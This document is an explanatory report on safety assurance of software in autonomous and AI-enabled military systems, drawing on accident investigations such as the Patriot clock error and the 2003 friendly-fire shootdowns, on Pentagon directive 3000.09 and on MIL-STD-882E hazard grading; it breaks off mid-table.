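# Safety assurance of software in autonomous and AI-enabled military systems

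## What safety assurance means when software replaces the operator

Safety assurance means using evidence to build justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and weapons, usually assuming that a trained person is at the controls. Military vehicles, vessels, aircraft and weapons increasingly run on software that acts with little or no human input. Armed forces must decide whether such a system may operate near their own troops before anyone has much experience of how it behaves. The evidence for that decision includes accident investigations, mathematical proofs, range tests and field records.

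### A supply truck and the basic terms

One example is an unarmed, uncrewed army truck that hauls water, food and ammunition from a supply point to an infantry company a few kilometres away. It weighs ten tonnes loaded and drives at up to 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h). Soldiers on the same track walk beside it, cross in front of it, unload it, and sometimes lie down near where it turns round. Cameras and a laser scanner feed a machine-learning component, whose behaviour engineers fit to data (here, a large collection of labelled pictures) instead of writing it as rules. It detects people and obstacles, and hand-written code then plans a path and works the brakes. A supervisor at the supply point watches four such trucks on a screen and can order any of them to stop by radio. All figures are illustrative.

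A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to an accident. The truck's main hazard is driving toward a soldier it will not avoid. The US military calls the accident itself a *mishap*, an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm, such as the truck striking the soldier. A hazard can occur many times without a mishap, because the soldier jumps clear or the truck happens to turn. Counting only mishaps misses those occasions, so we use a wider term, *unsafe outcome*, for a mishap or any state or action of the system that would lead to one if nothing intervened.

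*Safety-critical software* is software whose failure or wrong output could cause death, severe injury or major loss. The truck's person detector and brake control code are both safety-critical. The program that keeps the cargo list is not, unless the truck uses that list to keep fuel away from ammunition.

*Assurance* always concerns a particular claim, and consists of the tests and analyses that justify believing it. For the truck, the claim might be that it is acceptably safe at up to 8 metres per second, by day, on dry tracks, among soldiers who have trained with it. The places, weather, tasks and threats in the claim are its *operating conditions*, and evidence from dry tracks gives little assurance that the truck is safe on snow.

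People often use "autonomy" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) separates them, treating autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as a means of carrying the task out. An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control, whether or not it uses AI. A truck that picks its own path and speed is autonomous, and it would remain so if engineers replaced its machine-learning component with hand-written rules. AI is the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, and it need not involve any action. A program that predicts which truck engines will soon break down uses AI, but a mechanic decides what to do about it.

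### Safe, reliable, secure, lawful

Reliability is the property that people most often mistake for safety. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, defines it roughly as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. A reliable system can therefore be unsafe if its requirements overlook a hazard. Suppose the specification requires an autonomous truck to stop for any person who stands or walks in its path. A soldier lies prone to return fire, the detector labels him as low debris, and the truck drives over him and kills him. Every part met its specification, so the truck was reliable but unsafe. Likewise, if the specification of an air-defence gun calls for firing at any fast incoming object, a gun in perfect working order will fire at a friendly aircraft returning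 to base.

It works the other way round too. A truck that brakes for every shadow delivers nothing, and on a quiet track it is quite safe. (Under shellfire, a stationary truck full of ammunition may be the worse hazard, so "when in doubt, stop" is a weaker rule for an army than for a warehouse.)

Security concerns people who want the system to misbehave, such as an enemy who jams the supervisor's radio. It overlaps with safety because an attack can create a hazard. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons listed coding errors, human error and enemy cyber attack together as causes of failure. The evidence for safety and security differs, though. If dust blinds the cameras on one day in fifty, that frequency helps to predict next year's accidents. Past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks because the enemy chooses when to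 attack.

A weapon can be lawful but unsafe, like a rifle that sometimes fires when a soldier drops it. Safety and legality overlap, since a weapon too erratic to aim at a specific target would also be unlawful, but a finding that a weapon is lawful does not show that it is safe. This distinction is relevant to a dispute that AP reported in 2026. The AI company Anthropic asked for a contract that ruled out using its technology for fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. A use could meet that standard without anyone having shown that the system can carry it out safely.

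The presidential memorandum also defines robustness, steerability, controllability and AI security, but not safety. An office could meet all of these definitions and still field the truck that runs over prone soldiers, although the memorandum requires AI systems to comply with existing policy, which includes safety rules.

### What the driver did, and who does it now

The argument for assuring autonomous systems starts from the person they replace. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense describes a human operator as an independent layer of safety mitigation. Put a driver in the cab of the truck, with the software steering and the driver ready to take over. Suppose the software fails to recognise a soldier in its path once in 1,000 encounters, and the driver fails to brake in time in one of every 50 such cases. Then

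P(strike) = P(software misses) × P(driver fails, given that the software missed) = 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000.

The second factor stays small only if the driver's failures are independent of the software's, meaning that they have different causes. If the software mostly misses people in dust, and the driver cannot see through dust either, he may fail in half the cases where he is needed. The rate then rises to 1 in 2,000.

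Autonomy removes this layer or delays it. With nobody in the cab and nobody watching, the second factor becomes 1, and the truck strikes a soldier once in 1,000 encounters. That is fifty times as often as with the driver, although the software is unchanged. The supervisor in the tent restores only a little of the lost protection. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 12 metres before braking, and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 8. One second of radio delay adds 8 metres, for a total of 28. The supervisor also has four trucks to watch. If he is looking at the right one a quarter of the time and manages to stop it on half of those occasions, he prevents one strike in eight, which lowers the rate to about 1 in 1,140.

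Military planners foresee a similar change for weapons. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes humans as initiating actions today and envisions systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even if that remains so, a person who monitors is a weaker safeguard than one who initiates, because the action goes ahead if the monitor does nothing.

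When the operator can no longer prevent an accident, that task falls to the people who build and test the machine. The Department of Defense says autonomy moves "tremendous safety responsibility" from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Responsibility here means being in a position to prevent harm, and accountability for using the weapon does not move with it. Under the Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must still do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and weapon safety rules. A commander is therefore accountable for behaviour that other people settled months earlier, and has a strong reason to want to see their evidence.

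Developers can also hand over work to software by letting AI write the code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 holds development teams fully accountable for code that AI tools generate and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The reviewer is then the independent layer, and the concern about shared blind spots applies to the reviewer as it did to the driver.

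The driver judged each situation as it arose, with the soldier in front of him, but the designer has to judge in advance about a prone soldier or a dust cloud on a track he has never seen. The only good substitute for seeing the situation is evidence of how the truck behaves across its operating conditions. This evidence is hard to get because, as the guidebook points out, proving safety means proving that hazards do not exist, which is far harder than proving that something does. A single run in which the truck hits a dummy proves that the hazard is real, but a thousand clean runs do not prove that it is absent. The designer also has to build in what operators spend years learning on the job. In surveys for a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems, participants identified safety as the most critical challenge.

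Evidence gathered before fielding can cover only the conditions that somebody anticipated. Others will arise in war, such as a cracked lens or an enemy who has noticed that autonomous trucks stop for dummies. The system must therefore also warn its users when it is unsafe or may become so, early enough for them to act. Designing warnings that busy people will notice and believe is a research field in itself. The warnings must also reach other units that use the same truck, because a flaw that one unit discovers is probably present in all the trucks.

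This last step is an inference from the guidebook's premises. It also assumes that an army should not expose its soldiers to a machine merely because the people who built it feel confident. That assumption seems hard to reject, but acting on it takes time and money, and the most serious objection to the argument concerns those demands.

### Drivers make mistakes too

Drivers fall asleep, misjudge the ground and panic. The Department of Defense reports that accidents with its systems kill several people and destroy millions of dollars' worth of equipment every year, even with highly trained operators. A machine does not tire, can watch every side at once, and leaves no driver in the cab for a roadside bomb to kill. If a self-driving truck hits fewer soldiers than human drivers do, delaying it for another year of tests means more deaths, because people keep driving in the meantime. Hegseth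 has made a version of this argument policy for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his September 2026 instruction that commanders weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, which is part of a longer dispute about how much risk is acceptable.

Much of the objection is right. A person at the controls does not make a system safe, and the truck should be compared with real, imperfect drivers. Suppose those drivers strike a soldier once in 20,000 encounters. A truck that does so once in 40,000 would halve the deaths, while one that does so once in 1,000 would multiply them by twenty. The two trucks look the same from the outside, so someone has to measure their rates to show whether either is safer than a human driver. The objection therefore depends on assurance as much as the original argument did.

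Comparing the safety of autonomous trucks and human drivers is also difficult. Figures for drivers come from years of driving in mud, in darkness and under fire, whereas figures for a new truck come from its makers' tests, probably in easier conditions. Drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a flaw in the truck's person detector affects every truck running the same version and may cause failures across a whole brigade on the first morning of snow. An average that favours the truck can hide this risk. For some tasks the truck may still be safer, and where the evidence shows that it is, there is little reason to keep the driver.

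### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has turned parts of this reasoning into rules for weapons. It first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the new version, though longer, imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both and is meant to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful.

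Developers must verify that hardware and software meet their specification and validate that the specification suits the job. Validation should catch cases like the prone soldier. Tests must be realistic and include an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, and testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. After the weapon is fielded, testers must confirm that software changes have not degraded critical safety features, and the armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

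Other clauses limit the damage a failure can do. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and an area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. Such limits work even against faults that nobody foresaw, provided the limiting mechanism itself still works. For example, an automatic shutdown after ten minutes limits how long a faulty munition can do damage.

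The directive also preserves part of the operator's old role. It requires that trained operators be able to readily understand the controls and see which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. They must also get transparent feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. How much protection this gives depends on timing, because an operator who learns of a fault after the system fires cannot prevent that shot by switching it off.

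Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review. Three high-ranking officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some defensive systems supervised by an operator, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a base or a ship. These exempt systems must still meet the requirements for verification and testing.

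Pentagon policy does not guarantee that a human takes part in each decision to fire. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that even officers have misread. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human within the decision cycle. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says he was wrong. The policy therefore permits weapons without an operator as a safeguard, and safety assurance for those weapons has to depend almost entirely on the evidence. How much evidence is enough remains open, because the directive requires "sufficient confidence" without giving a number and leaves the Pentagon's research and engineering chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

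The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, unarmed platforms or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. The supply truck falls under both of the last two exclusions. This fits the directive's purpose, since a truck that runs over a soldier has not engaged a target, but the risk to the soldier is much the same whether or not the system is a weapon. The truck's builders still have the general US military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, which grades software by how much authority it has over a hazard. The Department of Defense's testing guidebook also recommends applying the directive's principles to all autonomous systems as a best practice, but a programme manager who is short of time can decline to do so.

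### The revision that the president ordered

These rules are due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum on AI in national security, which gives the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defense secretary) 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and orders annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for faster adoption with fewer barriers. It does not specify which of the directive's safeguards the new version should keep.

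The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No announcement of a new version had been found by early December. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon does not always publicise such changes. For example, it did not publicly disclose its approval of the targeting doctrine that Bloomberg News reviewed. The 2023 text is the latest known version, but it is uncertain whether it is still in force.

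Meanwhile, work on fielding autonomous systems has gone ahead. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on a plan of 30 November for a new four-star headquarters, which is to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists concern career fields for robotics, legal authorities from Congress and the choice of a commander, but do not include a revised directive.

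People outside the government disagree about what a revision should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the existing definitions but otherwise keep them. CSIS would go further and treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive could then cover software that never interacts with a munition, but it would still not cover a truck full of water.

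## What accident investigations show

Accident investigations are the most direct evidence of how military software has failed. Investigators start from a known unsafe outcome and work back through code, displays, messages and decisions. Some of the best-documented cases involve the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system whose computer follows hand-written rules. These cases are still relevant to newer systems because the Patriot classified targets by itself and its crew had little time to question its classifications.

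### The clock at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. It wounded another 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired. Congress asked its audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, to find out why. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) checked the Army's explanation against the program and traced the failure to how the computer handled time.

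When the radar picks up an object that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and examines only that region, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the missile's echo.

The computer counted time in ticks of a tenth of a second and converted the count into seconds before each prediction. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100..., a string that never ends, as one third never ends in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the string off. Cutting it after 23 places makes each tick too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds, a value that reproduces GAO's figures. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, so

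clock error after 100 hours = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.34 s.

The gate shifts by the clock error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO's result of 687 metres after 100 hours implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. (At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres.)

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift in per cent |
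|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 (target lost) |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

The last column extends a measurement by Israeli crews, who found a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, so the Israelis had attached their own. US commanders had decided against portable recorders because they feared an unexpected shutdown. The Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials there confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But they treated the Israeli experience as an exception and assumed that other crews ran the system for less than eight hours at a time. The Army had originally bought the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, where it was meant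 to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in Saudi Arabia the batteries mostly stayed where they were.

On 21 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was on its way, but it did not specify how long was too long. Officials knew that the system lost its target when the gate shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli data showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours, and at that rate the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. GAO found that the Army had not used the data to calculate this limit.

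By the time of the attack, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its last restart was around the day of the message or earlier. It had passed the 20-hour limit more than three days before the Scud arrived. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that a display showed the crew the growing error. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a crew that knew the limit could easily have done it every few hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, and Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. The Army could have sent the 20-hour limit by message, without any transport. After the war, it ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long running.

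### Patriot against friendly aircraft, 2003

Twelve years later, the Patriot system made the opposite error and targeted friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, causing no casualties. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

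A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the defense secretary independent advice, reviewed the incidents. It reported that in the two shootdowns the Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) and the other as a ballistic missile. The aircraft classified as a ballistic missile was the F/A-18. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, a comparison of military software accidents published in the *Texas National Security Review*, that Patriot radars placed close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks", false trajectories that resembled those of ballistic missiles.

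A separate system, "identification friend or foe", should have caught both errors. A ground station sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The military version in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support for a lasting repair. The military analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes, writes that operational tests had also revealed the tendency to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected it nor covered it in operator training.

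The Patriot crews were a weak safeguard against misclassification because most of what they knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it. Links to other radars were so weak that, in the task force's judgement, a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". The crews also had little time. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, also quoted by Ding, put the time they had to decide at about one minute. The Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

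That degree of automation suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each of about 60 Patriot units could have observed every flight, there were about 2.5 million occasions for a mistake, and two shootdowns amount to less than one per million. At that rate, a trial with a thousand friendly passes would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a shootdown. But the identification failures behind such shootdowns appeared in exercise after exercise, so anyone who counted these unsafe outcomes as well as mishaps had ample warning.

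The task force wanted the Pentagon to fix Mode IV, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, connect the air-defence systems better and give operators more control, and to update the software, displays and training accordingly. According to Ding, the military did upgrade the software and adjust the displays. He doubts that more control would have saved many aircraft, since even a veteran crew would have had the same minute to decide and the same faulty identification. His doubt seems justified unless the military also connects the systems better, because an operator can correct a machine only with information that the machine lacks or has processed wrongly. Greater operator control can also weaken the Patriot's defence against missiles, which the task force called a substantial success in the same war.

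### Uncrewed boats and an uncrewed jet, 2025 and 2026

Much less is on record about accidents involving newer autonomous systems. On 23 June 2025 an uncrewed US Navy boat capsized the boat towing it out of a Californian harbour and threw that boat's captain into the water. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy command in charge said that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command" that started its engine. It called the finding preliminary, halted the exercise for a safety review, and did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the engine to start.

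The journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The boat was a 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), built by BlackSea Technologies and running control software from the defence contractor L3Harris. Its autonomy mode should have stayed off until it was well out to sea. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that unlocked that mode. Once active, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was tied to one by a rope. It sped off, swerved from side to side across the towboat's bow and tipped the towboat over. Then, for reasons that remain unclear, it turned and headed towards the man in the water until another captain steered his own vessel in between. The episode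 lasted about three minutes.

The towboat's captain could not take control. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of the boat's mode. The 80-metre rule was sensible at sea but made the boat dangerous under tow, a situation in which the designers had not expected it to operate. In that respect, the accident resembles the case of the truck whose specification omitted prone soldiers. This is an inference from Manson's description, since the investigation's full reasoning is not public.

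Less is known about a collision the following month. Reuters, which obtained videos, reported that one uncrewed boat stalled during a naval test and another hit it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat as approaching at high speed and riding up after it hit a wave. BlackSea made one of the boats and its rival Saronic made the other. The only published explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that both accidents stemmed from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then suspended a contract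 with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, but the suspension does not establish who was at fault.

Such tentative explanations are quickly repeated as fact. An AI-generated entry in a public incident database, OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), attributes the accidents to "AI-related malfunctions". The Navy's and Manson's accounts of the capsizing both begin with a mistaken command, and neither mentions an error by a machine-learning component. Counting AI accidents from such labels would give the wrong total.

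The boats have since gone into wider use. In July 2026 US forces used three Saronic Corsairs to strike the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, and a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026).

The cause of a 2026 crash is better established. On 6 April, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that the Air Force wants to fly alongside piloted fighters, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The manufacturer's statement, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses both figures to calculate how strongly the aircraft will respond to its controls. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics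 President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new design for this prototype.

Defense One (2026) reported that the Air Force took part in the investigation, the company changed the software, and the aircraft flew again on 20 May. In a test reported on 1 December, a YFQ-42A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The official explanation identifies the faulty calculation but not how the wrong figures arose or why earlier tests did not expose them. Other designers would need to know both to avoid the same mistake.

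### Does the trouble start in development?

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the causes of such accidents often date from years earlier. Contractors have usually built military software by the *waterfall* model, in which they fix the requirements first and then design, write, test and deliver in sequence. The soldiers or sailors who will use the software see it near the end, when changing its design is slow and expensive. Systems therefore enter service with confusing displays and with hazards that a user would have spotted at once, including some that testers had found and reported.

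Ding contrasts this theory with two older ones. According to *normal accident theory*, accidents are unavoidable in systems that have complex interactions between their parts and leave little time to react. Proponents of *high reliability theory* reply that some organisations run dangerous technology safely for years through training, deference to experienced staff and a habit of learning from failures. He thinks both theories start too late, when the system is already in service, and overlook the companies that wrote the software.

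To compare the three theories, he traces four American cases in detail and checks each against what every theory would predict. He deliberately chose accidents that other scholars treat as typical of the rival theories. The strongest evidence for his own theory is a known hazard that arose during development, added no complexity and that training could not have eliminated. His sources include declassified documents and interviews with people who built and tested the systems.

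In the earliest case, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display showed altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy's only involvement in reviewing the requirements was one meeting of a few hours.

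The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's touch-screen controls let crew at different stations take over the steering and made it hard to tell which station controlled which propeller. The Navy surveyed its crews about such controls only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones. Ding's third accident case is the Patriot missile system in 2003, where the neglected identification failures fit his theory well.

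His fourth case is a success. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force scheduled flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run, which continually revises its programs with the people who use them. When heavy demand caused outages, the team deployed several fixes within 12 hours, guided by users in the operations centre.

The rival theories still explain some of the evidence. The *Vincennes* crew may have asked about a track number that Aegis had automatically reassigned from the airliner to a landing US Navy aircraft. Normal accident theory predicts this kind of coincidence, but Ding argues that designers should have foreseen the risk and added an alert. On the *McCain*, investigators found that the crew was exhausted and had too little training on the system, which supports the high reliability view.

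The Patriot failure at Dhahran, Ding's introductory example, supports his argument less well than he suggests. He writes that the correction was not a priority because specialists did not expect such long running times, and that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the failure. But according to GAO's chronology, the developers received user feedback and corrected the software in five days. The problems that followed were slow delivery and a warning that did not say how many hours of running were too long. An organisation that was good at learning from its users might well have included that figure.

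The comparison is also too small to establish how much the development method matters. Waterfall development was standard for American military software, so it would appear in the history of almost any system, whether or not the system had an accident. The one success in the comparison lasted 17 days and involved planning software, whose errors would have had different consequences from those of a weapon. Ding acknowledges these limits of the Kabul case. Another audit of Navy programmes, completed in March 2025, found that setting fixed requirements early had held back a large uncrewed ship and an uncrewed submarine, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO: U.S. Navy's Unmanned Systems Programs Needed Restructuring*. But the harm it reported was delay, and the audit predates the boat accidents.

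Early trials with users probably reduce accidents in service, but they also expose those users to software at its least mature, so the trials need safeguards. The Pentagon told Reuters that its drone trials followed a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry", which is close to what Ding recommends. An accident in those trials put a man in the water and revealed that the boats lacked a mode display before the Navy relied on them in combat.

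### What case reports leave out

An accident report omits the hours when nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often a system fails. Suppose an army reports that its autonomous supply trucks struck three soldiers in a year, and that the human drivers they replaced struck a soldier once in 20,000 encounters. The three accident reports could be identical whether the trucks encountered soldiers 3,000 times that year or 120,000 times. In the first case, the trucks struck a soldier once in 1,000 encounters, 20 times as often as the drivers did. In the second, they struck a soldier once in 40,000 encounters, half as often as the drivers.

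Even when figures exist, the friendly-fire rate depends on the denominator. Ding counts the three friendly-fire incidents of 2003 as a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements, although in one of them the aircraft fired, not the Patriot. Counting only the Patriot's own engagements gives two out of 11, and counting friendly sorties gives one shootdown in 20,500. The share of engagements matters to a commander deciding whether to let a battery fire automatically, while a pilot cares more about the risk per sortie. To supply such figures, armed forces' incident-reporting systems would have to record ordinary operation as carefully as accidents.

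Secrecy also hides much of what outsiders could learn from military accidents. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and even the task force often had too little data to determine exact causes. A civilian investigation shows the kind of detail that outsiders lack. In 2024 a motorboat ran over a small uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the vessel's remote pilot was working from home with its navigation cameras switched off, and that its hull stood one foot above the water in three-foot waves. The board found that the vessel was inadequately monitored and too hard to see, and made recommendations to the vessel's maker and the Coast Guard. Designers of similar boats can act on those findings, but they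 can learn very little from the public accounts of the Navy's July collision.

Hindsight distorts analysis of the cases that become public, because investigators know which of many weaknesses mattered. Ding partly avoids this by using a GAO report on weapons testing. The report came out three weeks after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, but it drew on interviews that had ended in March 1988, more than three months before the shootdown. It listed serious limitations in the testing of Aegis, including that crews could often guess when and from where a test threat would come. Someone who knew of these limitations beforehand could still hardly have predicted that the lack of a climb or descent indicator would contribute to the shootdown.

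The causes investigators find also tend to depend on where they look. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Military officers usually staff such boards, and Ding suspects that they prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. Early inquiries into the shootdown emphasized that a crew under stress saw the attack it expected. Later studies put more weight on information overload and an awkward display. The same records support both accounts, and which one investigators accept determines whether the remedy is better training or a new display.

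Nobody seriously disputes the calculation of the clock error at Dhahran, but how much the error contributed to the deaths is less certain. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well the Patriot worked in that war, involving two official Army studies and an analysis by two MIT scientists. With a correct clock, the battery could have tracked the Scud and fired at it, but the calculation does not show whether it would have stopped the warhead from reaching the barracks.

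## Hazard analysis and the grading of software by its authority

Hazard analysts list what could go wrong with a system before anyone is hurt, judge how bad it would be, and decide how much work to put into preventing it. The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for this analysis in MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). The standard can apply to a supply truck as well as to a missile, and the department requires designers of autonomous weapons to follow it under Directive 3000.09.

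### Severity, probability and software

The standard defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. It has four severity categories. A *Catastrophic* mishap could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A *Critical* mishap could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A *Marginal* mishap could make someone miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and a *Negligible* mishap would do less harm than that. Severity doesn't depend on probability, so a truck that could kill one soldier has a Catastrophic hazard even if such a death is unlikely.

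Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, and a matrix turns each pair of severity and probability into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. An optional appendix gives example figures. A probability of one in ten or more is Frequent, for instance, and one between a thousandth and a millionth is Remote. The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Take a truck that strikes a soldier once in 40,000 encounters. Per encounter, the probability is 0.000025, which is Remote, and a Catastrophic hazard at that level is a Serious risk. But if the truck meets soldiers 30 times a day on 200 days a year, it has 60,000 encounters in ten years, and

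P(at least one strike in ten years) = 1 − (1 − 1/40,000)^60,000 ≈ 0.78.

Over its life, the same truck therefore has a Frequent hazard and a High risk. The standard accepts either way of counting if the programme documents its numerical definitions.

Designers should eliminate a hazard if they can. The standard lists the remaining remedies in decreasing order of effectiveness: changing the design, adding devices that interrupt the accident, adding warnings, and finally relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone. The Army's message to Patriot crews about long running times belonged to this weakest group, although the hazard was of the most serious kind. The button that engineers added to the uncrewed boat after it capsized its towboat ranks higher, because it interrupts the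 accident.

Software fits badly into a scheme based on probability. Engineers can measure how quickly brake pads wear out by testing a large sample, but software does not wear out. A flaw is present in every copy and does harm whenever the triggering conditions arise. With the Patriot's clock error, the chance of failure depended on how long crews left the computer running. The Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out estimating it from historical data. When analysts chart how failures combine into an accident, they often cautiously assign software failure a probability of 1 if they have no evidence for a better figure.

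### Five degrees of authority

For software, the standard therefore uses authority instead of probability. Authority means how much control the software has over something dangerous and whether anyone or anything else could intervene. The standard sorts software functions by authority into five *software control categories*. The category and the severity of the possible mishap together determine a *software criticality index* from 1 (most critical) to 5 (irrelevant to safety), shown in the last four columns of the table.

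| Control category | Example on the truck | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
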